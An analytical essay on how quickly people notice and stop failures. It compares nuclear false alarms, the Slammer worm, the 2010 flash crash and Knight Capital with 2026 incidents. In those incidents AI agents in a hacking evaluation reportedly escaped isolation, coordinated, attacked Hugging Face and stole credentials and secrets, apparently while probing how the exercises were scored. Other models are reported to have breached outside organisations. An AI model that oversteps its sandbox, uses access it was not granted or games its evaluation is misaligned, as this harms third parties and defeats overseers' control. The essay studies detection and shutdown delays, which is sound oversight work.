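| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held the 3,703 routine conferences when a sensor picked up something harmless or when technicians changed a sensor's position or settings, so they should not be read as attack alarms. The 147 conferences about possible threats are a better count, at about one every four days. NORAD staff estimated that a computer or communications fault sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these faults before June 1980.

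Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects in the sky. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a spent rocket stage about to fall out of orbit and registered it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference by telephone at four in the morning. Odom told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three west-coast radars had indicated the launch "with high confidence" and had predicted an impact in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the Pentagon duty officer should have called a higher-level conference that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The duty staff considered this but did not do it at once. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone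 Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that were left.

The other real objects were Soviet missiles that a submarine crew fired near the Kuril Islands during training in March 1980. NORAD's first estimate of where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, the conference ended five minutes later, after officers worked out that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had begun to taxi by then.

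### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a simulated massive Soviet attack as if it were real. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulation came from software that NORAD was using to test its new computers, and it passed "inexplicably" into the live display. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

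The best account of the timing is a memo that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at NORAD could not tell immediately that the attack was false. But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds their officers had noticed inconsistencies. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. The officers formally judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes.

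The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives slightly different times, with three minutes of test data and eight minutes before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. The two accounts may start timing at different moments or stop at different decisions.

The most consequential decisions that day were to send up aircraft. NORAD scrambled ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown told Carter that the military was tightening the procedures for both actions.

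Accounts conflict over whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote that nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any nuclear force to a higher alert. He had a reason to reassure the president, but his account deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks of the event and had access to everyone involved.

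The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the alarm and complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried that, according to press reports, nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The Pentagon thought this showed that the officers had dealt with the error at the right level.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

The alarms of 1980 had a simpler cause, a faulty computer chip. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in the multiplexer, the device that assembled the messages, and it began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route, and nobody there could see what the other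 command posts were receiving.

The first errors, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on them. The second episode began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. Brown described its timing to Carter a few days later in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two missiles, then 200 |
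| Under 2 | The command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference that followed ends |
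| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Officers doubted the warning from the start, because the same display boards that showed the missiles also showed that no satellite or radar had detected any. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and that different command posts were seeing different numbers. By the time the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference, everybody was convinced the data were wrong. He called it to make sure all the posts knew this and to end the incident.

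The conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off as a precaution, under standard procedure. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later NORAD's engineers ran the system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error so they could find it. It recurred at 3:38 p.m. A program they had installed to catch it failed to do so in time, and Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, so officers dealt with this alarm without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The bomber alert still lasted 17 minutes.

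The best-documented nuclear false alarm is the one from June 1980. Defense Secretary Brown wrote down the times within days, two senators checked the account, and several laboratories examined the chip and blamed it for the errors. Brown had to tell President Carter, however, that the chip had not failed again in tests.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. They also defended the order to start the bombers' engines, because it was reversible and the crews would have had very little time to escape a real attack. But they were bothered by an "air of confusion" after everyone knew that the data were wrong. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the fault.

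### Brzezinski's phone call

The best-known story about these alarms concerns a more senior person, Brzezinski, and comes from the 1996 memoirs of Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff and later ran the CIA and the Pentagon. Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, so he waited for confirmation before waking him. Odom called again and said there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

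Gates did not give a date, but he blamed exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979. Several details fit 3 June 1980 better. The November alarm is usually timed to the morning working hours in Washington, while the June one began at 2:26 a.m. The number 2,200 consists of 2s and zeros, which is what the faulty chip produced. Odom was also on the line that night in June, and the National Security Archive quotes him describing the conference call as "eerie". Gates was writing some 16 years later and may have merged the two alarms.

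If the story is roughly right, it matters more than the duty officers' quick doubts. Brzezinski was one step from the president, and by Gates's account he was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. He knew only what Odom told him by telephone, while the duty officers could see on their own screens that the sensors had detected nothing. He did well to wait for confirmation, but he did not detect the error himself. If the third call had come two minutes later, he would have passed the alarm on to Carter.

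Carter was not part of the decision on 3 June. Brzezinski (1980) told Brown that the president had read a fact sheet about the incident on the morning of 5 June and sent it back with two questions. So the American alarms of these years tested the officers who assess warnings, and perhaps once a national security adviser, but no president had to deliberate in the seven minutes that Blair's timeline allows.

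### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile. They then reported four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was an engineer who helped run the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. He decided the reports were false.

The satellites had registered sunlight as missile exhaust. They flew in Molniya orbits, long ellipses that kept them high over the northern hemisphere for hours at a time. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, past the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against space. This arrangement usually kept reflected sunlight out of the sensors. But that day, while it was still afternoon in the American West, the sun, the satellite and some high clouds over the missile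 fields lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. Soviet engineers later guarded against this by checking the reports against a satellite in a different orbit.

Petrov gave three reasons for his doubts. He had learned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had also not confirmed the launch after several minutes.

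The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because Soviet radars could not see over the horizon and would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. Petrov based his judgement mainly on his beliefs about American plans and Soviet engineering, which Boyd would have called orientation.

Petrov's job was to assess the satellite data and report to his superiors. He could not launch anything, although popular accounts often describe him as having his finger on the button. If he had reported the attack as genuine, officers above him would have had to accept his report and pass it to the General Staff and the political leadership. Blair called the incident the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war, but Khromov's notes suggest that a false report from Petrov might have produced a preliminary command rather than a launch.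 That command would still have raised the readiness of the Soviet forces at a very bad moment, and American intelligence might have noticed.

The record of the Petrov incident is much thinner than that of the American alarms. The incident remained secret until the 1990s, and most of what outsiders know comes from the memories of Petrov and General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded Soviet missile defence. Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors about the alarm as it happened. He said they praised him at first and then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log, a failure that helps explain why nobody can give an exact timeline.

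### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from northern Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. It climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres and fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch. It looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been the start of an attack, because a nuclear explosion at high altitude might have blinded their radars. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

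In the usual version, the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened his nuclear briefcase and had a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), which presents both Western and Russian accounts, quotes Peter Pry, a former CIA official, calling the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". The American writer Joseph Cirincione believed Yeltsin's senior officers had advised him to launch.

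Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, had talked to the defence minister and the generals, and had followed the rocket's path from beginning to end. He was boasting, not describing a narrow escape. The Independent's *How Boris saved the Kremlin* reports that he complained about journalists who kept calling the army weak, and that he said it had taken less than a minute to establish where the rocket came from and where it would land. His chief of the General Staff made almost the same boast and hoped that foreign observers of the war in Chechnya, which was going badly, would take note.

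Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. In a 2020 interview with Russia Matters, he said that it probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning forces, and that people who knew the system had told him the incident was not serious. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the day after. He said that Russia would not have launched in response to one missile, and that its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory. He put the danger at about 3 out of 10.

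The Kremlin had a reason to exaggerate, because it wanted to remind the West that Russia was still a nuclear power. So did the branches of the military that ran the warning system. They were trying to avoid a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces, and impressing the president could help them. But Podvig's version also has a weak point, because Yeltsin said he had used the briefcase on the day of the launch. If the scene took place a day later, Yeltsin either misled the press or was misled himself.

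A third account falls between the two. Nikolai Sokov, who had worked in the Russian foreign ministry, wrote in 1997 that the system did activate the briefcase automatically and that officials assessed the situation within minutes. He added that the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, likewise told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

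The radar crews and their commanders probably resolved the 1995 alarm by tracking the rocket until they could see that it was flying away from Russia. It is uncertain whether a president also judged it well. Because no log has been published, the incident is poor evidence of how leaders perform in a decision window, even though it is the only case in which one may have opened.

### What an alarm is worth

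A calculation shows why the officers were right to doubt the alerts at first. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rates. Suppose real attacks come once a century and serious false alerts once a year. Suppose also that a second sensor, which works on a different principle, confirms 95% of real attacks and 1% of false alerts. Over 10,000 years, these rates would give the following numbers.

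| | Real attacks | False alerts | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor gives an alert | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Second sensor confirms it | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Second sensor sees nothing | 5 | 9,900 | 0.05% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the new evidence by how much likelier that evidence is in a real attack than in a false alert:

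odds after confirmation = (1/100) × (0.95/0.01) = 0.95.

Odds of 0.95 to 1 are a probability of 0.95/1.95, or about 49%, that the attack is real, even after confirmation by a sensor that almost never confirms a false alert. A president would need a probability of 99% to justify launching if a mistaken launch did a hundred times as much harm as a failure to launch.

The last row of the table is closer to what happened in 1979 and 1980. When the second sensor detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 2,000. The officers in those alarms had several sensors to consult, and none detected an attack. They judged correctly, but the evidence made that fairly easy.

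A second sensor's confirmation is much weaker evidence if one cause can make both sensors give false alerts. Suppose a shared fault, such as an error in a computer that processes both sets of data, makes the second sensor confirm 20% of false alerts instead of 1%. It would then confirm 2,000 false alerts along with the 95 real attacks, and a confirmed alert would be real less than 5% of the time. The direct lines from the sensors to the command posts mattered so much in 1979 because they let officers check NORAD's computers against data that had not passed through those computers.

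### Calm and tension

The starting rate of one attack a century would be too low in a crisis. If officers thought a real attack ten times as likely, they should put the chance that an alert was real at about 9% if it was unconfirmed and about 90% if it was confirmed. The same alert would rightly alarm them more, even though the equipment was no more reliable.

Something like this probably helped in 1979. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism to low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks that officers might have launched bombers, rather than just starting their engines, in a political crisis or if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

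Petrov dismissed the 1983 alarm even though Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. In 1995 relations were far better, but the warning still caused an alert. Chatham House, the London think tank, chose these two incidents for a study of nuclear decisions partly to compare the effect of the security environment. But comparing them can't isolate that effect, because the equipment, the people and the apparent threat also differed.

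Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm would also have been a bad general rule. He expected a real attack to be massive and saw only five missiles. In November 1979, American screens falsely showed a massive attack, and an officer who applied Petrov's test mechanically would have believed it. In 1995, Russian officers worried about a single missile because a real attack might have begun with one, a possibility the same test would have led them to ignore.

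### What the successes can prove

None of the missile warnings was real, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking at it would have had a perfect record. The false alarms therefore show that people can avoid mistaking a false warning for an attack. A warning system also needs people to recognise a real attack in time, and the false alarms can't show whether the same people would.

American officials worried about this. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was disturbed by what he saw as complacency about false alerts. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. That made false alerts less likely, but in a real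 attack it would also give the bombers a few seconds or minutes less to escape.

The sample is also small. If each serious alarm had a chance *q* of leading to a nuclear launch, the chance that *n* alarms would all end safely is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

The five alarms of October and November 1979, June 1980, 1983 and 1995 all ended safely. If *q*, the chance that an alarm doesn't end safely, were 10%, all five would end safely 59% of the time. Even if *q* were 45%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so five safe outcomes are too few to rule out a risk that no government would knowingly accept. By the same 5% test, the 147 smaller alarms of 1979 and 1980 give a tighter limit on *q* of about 2%, but almost all of them ended long before they reached anyone with the power to launch.

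These false alarms are also a biased sample. If one had started a large nuclear war, there might be no historians left to count it, or no records for them to use. People looking back from a world without such a war will find only alarms that ended safely, whether the danger was small or large. The record of air-defence crews is less biased in this way, because the world survived their mistakes and investigators could study them. The Vincennes and Patriot shootings include fatal mistakes made in minutes with good equipment. Officers in nuclear command centres are probably not immune to the same errors, although they have more sensors to check and more colleagues to ask.

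### Withholding action and stopping a harm

In each case, people handled the alarm successfully by not acting on it, which was also the default. If Petrov had been unable to respond, no missile would have been launched as a result. An American president who says nothing by minute 17 of Blair's timeline has, in effect, decided not to launch on warning. The people involved also didn't need to understand the fault to avoid a disaster. NORAD took days to trace the errors of June 1980 to a chip, and the delay did no harm.

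Holding back has a downside if the attack is real. Odom thought the short deadline itself was the problem. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), he urged reforms that would let a president ride out an attack and respond when he chose, instead of in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

Stopping something that has already begun is harder, because doing nothing lets the harm continue. In a small example from the alarm of 3 June 1980, officers doubted the data from the beginning and were convinced within minutes that the data were wrong. Yet the bomber crews did not stand down for 33 minutes, and an aircraft took off in the Pacific after NORAD had declared that there was no threat.

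Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 shows the same gap more clearly. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January, during a period of tension with North Korea, the state's emergency agency sent a message to mobile phones across the islands. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to take shelter and said this was not a drill. No sensor had detected a missile. A supervisor had started an unannounced exercise at a change of shift, and an officer who mistook it for a real attack sent the live alert.

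The state's senior military officer confirmed with the US Pacific Command at about 8:10 that there was no missile. A few minutes later the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped it from going to more phones but did not notify the people who had already received it. Officials posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The second message to mobile phones went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the first.

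The agency took about three minutes to discover that the warning was false and another 35 to tell everyone who had received it. Meanwhile people were saying goodbye to their families and putting children down storm drains. The agency had prepared a message for an attack but no correction, so its staff had to write one and consult federal officials about whether they could send it over the same system. None of these steps required difficult judgement about missiles.

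Operators of a failing AI system would usually be in the position of the Hawaiian officials rather than Petrov's. If an agent is already deleting files or copying itself, suspecting that something is wrong doesn't help until someone cuts the agent off. For such a failure, Hawaii's 38 minutes are more relevant than Petrov's few minutes of doubt, although one state agency with no plan for correcting its own mistake can hardly represent all institutions. After the alert, Hawaii required a second person to approve any live warning and added a cancellation message that staff could send within seconds.

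## How fast machine failures ran and how long people took to stop them

Whether a delay like Hawaii's 38 minutes matters depends on how quickly a failure does harm. Real failures of automated systems have lasted from a few thousandths of a second to several weeks, though people who fear that AI will act too fast for its operators to stop it usually imagine a failure that is over in minutes or less.

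Comparing machine failures requires knowing when each one began, when the main damage occurred, when somebody responsible recognized the failure (which ends the detection lag), and when it was stopped. A machine-speed failure is one in which most of the damage comes before the people responsible could have decided on a response.

### The Slammer worm, 2003

Slammer is the clearest example of a machine-speed failure. It was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human help, and it attacked machines running Microsoft database software. It began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

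*Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), by the same six researchers, explains how they measured this. The worm sent copies of itself to random internet addresses, so some copies arrived at blocks of unused addresses. A network of such addresses at the University of Wisconsin logged everything it received, and the researchers scaled up its counts to the whole internet. After about three minutes, infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes a second. Growth then slowed, mainly because the worm had clogged the connections it needed.

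The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true number was higher. A worm that starts on one machine and doubles every 8.5 seconds would reach 75,000 in about two minutes and 18 seconds, close to the three minutes they observed.

Network staff reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour. Luckily, the worm used a port that few other programs needed, so the filters blocked almost no legitimate traffic. They relieved the congestion but did not limit the worm's spread, because it had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines long before anyone installed a filter.

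Infections by an earlier worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes in July 2001. At that rate, the worm would take about ten hours to reach 75,000 machines, and filters installed within an hour could have prevented most of the infections. The same staff with the same tools would have been too slow to be of any use against the later worm.

People could have stopped Slammer only before it started. A security researcher found the weakness in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the weakness became public. The owners of the 75,000 infected machines had about six months to install the patch.

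### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. It sold about 35,000 in the next 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official findings. In total, longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts in that time and bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders had to take up the difference, and the price fell steeply.

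At 2:45:28, exactly when the E-Mini reached its low for the day, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange had designed the pause to stop a price fall from setting off a chain of automatic sales. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade (IFM 2011). Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised, according to the official report, as quoted in Drum (2010).

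The five-second pause was a pre-set response, triggered during a crash that gave people about 13 minutes to react between its start and the lowest price. Five seconds is barely enough for a person to read a screen, but it is a long time for trading programs, and it let buyers' orders accumulate. The recovery followed the pause so closely that the pause probably helped, though we can't rule out from a single crash that the price would have recovered anyway.

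It protected only the E-Mini market. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the report by the American futures and securities regulators, treats the fall in the E-Mini and the trouble in individual shares as separate crises. The second started at about 2:45, as the E-Mini was recovering. Some shares in large companies traded at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The original selling program ran until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

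### Price jumps faster than a person can react

Traders could watch the 2010 crash as it happened. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for price movements too brief for people to follow. They used share prices from several American exchanges between January 2006 and February 2011, with each trade timed to the millisecond.

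They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up again and fell by more than 0.8% in total. An upward spike had to meet the same conditions in reverse. They measured the duration from the first tick to the last. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, or about 14 per trading day across all the shares. In one crash, a share lost 14% of its price in 25 thousandths of a second.

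Johnson and colleagues noted that people need about a second to notice a danger and react to it. Even a chess grandmaster takes around 0.65 seconds to see that her king is in trouble. They found that extreme events became much more common at durations below these response times, and that the mix of large and small events also changed. They inferred that the market shifts from one where people and machines interact to one where only machines do. In their model, sudden jumps occur because many programs choose from only a few strategies and so crowd into the same trades.

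No person could have responded during a 25-millisecond crash, but price records don't show who sent the orders or why. A single large sell order can use up the best bids and then trade at lower and lower prices, producing ten downward ticks without any program reacting to another. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon attributed most of the short crashes they studied in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) to a type of order that can do this. A person could have sent some of those orders by hand.

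The number of events also depends on the cut-offs. A 0.8% change is large for a share in a big bank but is less than one cent on a one-dollar share. Most of these events harmed only the people who traded during them. The study shows that thousands of abrupt movements ended before anybody could react, but not that a serious failure would be equally fast.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives these details, and Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

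In late July a technician had installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-sending servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a program the company had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., customers' orders activated that program. The program was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but engineers had moved its counting function years earlier, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, at nearly 1,500 a second, and lost an average of more than $10 million a minute.

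Knight had an earlier chance to find the error. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the old program. Nobody acted on them. The company had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up in one of the company's accounts, but they could not tell where it came from. They left the system connected to the market while they looked for the cause. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program on those servers as well.

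Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's position, but no software enforced it and the monitoring screen did not display it. By the end, Knight had accumulated positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic cut-off at that point would probably have prevented nearly all of the loss, although the account also held positions from other sources, which might have set off some false alarms. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

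Forty-five minutes is more than six times as long as an American president gets to deliberate about a nuclear launch. Knight's staff spent the time trying to find out what had gone wrong, although the urgent decision was whether to disconnect the system. The SEC found that the company had no procedures for such an incident and no clear rule about when to disconnect.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

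The failures of AI agents in 2026 lasted much longer. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by giving agents a set of exercises called ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercises were scored. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, relying for much of the analysis on AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

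According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The report is also the source for most of the times below.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity; on-call staff link it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
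| 5 July | While investigating an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action in the attack |
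| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the active tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

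#### The company under attack

Hugging Face noticed the attack well before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday the 13th at the earliest, detection took at least 43 hours. It probably took no more than 58, because the last action came that Monday afternoon, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) places that action after network access was cut.

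The attack began on a Saturday, which may explain part of the delay. Hugging Face said afterwards that it had improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

AI also helped the defenders. A language model that sorts through security signals flagged the intrusion, and other models analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company couldn't use the first models it tried because their providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code. Staff switched to an open model on their own machines and advised other companies to have one ready before an incident. They didn't say how much time they lost, but a company that had already chosen and tested such a model would have avoided the delay.

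It is less clear who ended the attack. Hugging Face removed the intruders and replaced the stolen credentials, but METR found that many agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. The defenders therefore did not cause all of the slowdown.

#### The company that ran the agents

OpenAI's own systems did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended, although staff had seen several warning signs before it began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching parts of the internet that were off limits. Staff investigated the 27 June alert and traced it to the right test. In early July they found a serious breach, repaired the server within hours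 and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, it wrote again about stolen credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials because the attackers had used them.

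The alert of 19 July concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a storage service and took control of more of the company's computing systems. One agent completed its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

Starting a shutdown was also much quicker than finishing one. OpenAI blocked new runs of the test by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it found another version still running and shut that down too.

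### Other AI incidents in 2026

OpenAI took even longer to learn that on 18 June its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found out in August, six to eleven weeks later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after finding out and 84 days after the access.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached outside organisations, in incidents dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that the models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Three to four months passed between the earliest incident and the disclosure, but Anthropic may have known about the incident for part of that time, so this is only an upper limit on how long detection took.

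The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI also stopped a training run after an incident on 20 September, a step its on-call staff had decided against in June. Without the times of the alert and the shutdown, it is impossible to tell whether the company had become faster at noticing trouble or at acting on it.

### The cases compared

The table sets these failures beside a nuclear launch on Blair's timeline, in which the president deliberates for seven minutes.

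| Case | Onset | Main damage | Recognition | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear attack (planned response)** | Missiles leave the ground | First impacts after 27 to 30 minutes | Warning teams report by minute 4 | Nobody can stop the missiles; **the president deliberates from minute 10 to 17** |
| Short price jumps, 2006–2011 | First price tick | Under 1.5 seconds | Afterwards, if at all | The movement ends by itself |
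| Slammer, 2003 | Just before 05:30 UTC | Over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes | Within an hour | Filters within an hour, too late to limit the spread |
| Share crash, 2010 | 2:32 p.m. | E-Mini at its lowest after 13 minutes | The exchange's software reacts at 2:45:28 | Five-second pause; individual shares recover later |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 9:30 a.m. | Builds up over 45 minutes | At about the opening of the market | After 45 minutes |
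| Hugging Face, 2026 | 11 July, 04:38 UTC | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face: probably 13 July; OpenAI: 19 to 20 July | Attack ends 13 July; OpenAI begins stopping its tests on 19 July |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | 18 June | – | August | – |
| Anthropic's breaches, 2026 | From April | – | By 30 July | – |
| OpenAI training run, 2026 | 20 September | – | – | OpenAI stops the run |

Only Slammer and the price jumps clearly did most of their damage in less than the 21 minutes of the American launch response. The E-Mini also reached its low within that time, but the exchange's prepared response was fast enough to help. Staff at Knight and OpenAI had more time than an American president would have, but used it badly.

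### Noticing, understanding and deciding

In the Hugging Face case, the alert of 19 July came eight days and seven hours after the first theft of data, and OpenAI first tried to stop the tests five and a half hours after that. By this count, detection accounts for 97% of the delay. Even if OpenAI's staff had acted instantly on the alert, the attack on Hugging Face would already have been over for six days.

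That percentage depends on what counts as the stop. If the delay is measured to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last version of the model, detection accounts for a little under half of it, and finding everything that had to be switched off accounts for most of the rest. People spent some of the five and a half hours working out what the alert meant rather than making the decision.

The 27 June alert is harder to classify this way. The monitoring tool worked, and the on-call staff identified the test behind the activity two weeks before the attack. They knew enough to stop the test but judged it unnecessary, so neither a faster sensor nor a faster decision would have helped. Boyd's followers would call this a failure of orientation, because the staff saw unusual behaviour by a test program and did not recognise a group of agents that might attack another company. That interpretation is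 easier with hindsight, and security teams receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless. But pausing an internal test disrupts little, so by the calculation for false alarms that do little harm, even a small suspicion would have justified a pause.

At Knight, the pattern was almost the opposite. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the start and spent nearly all of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. The 97 unread e-mails account for a separate delay of 89 minutes, during which the company had evidence of a fault but nobody was expected to read it.

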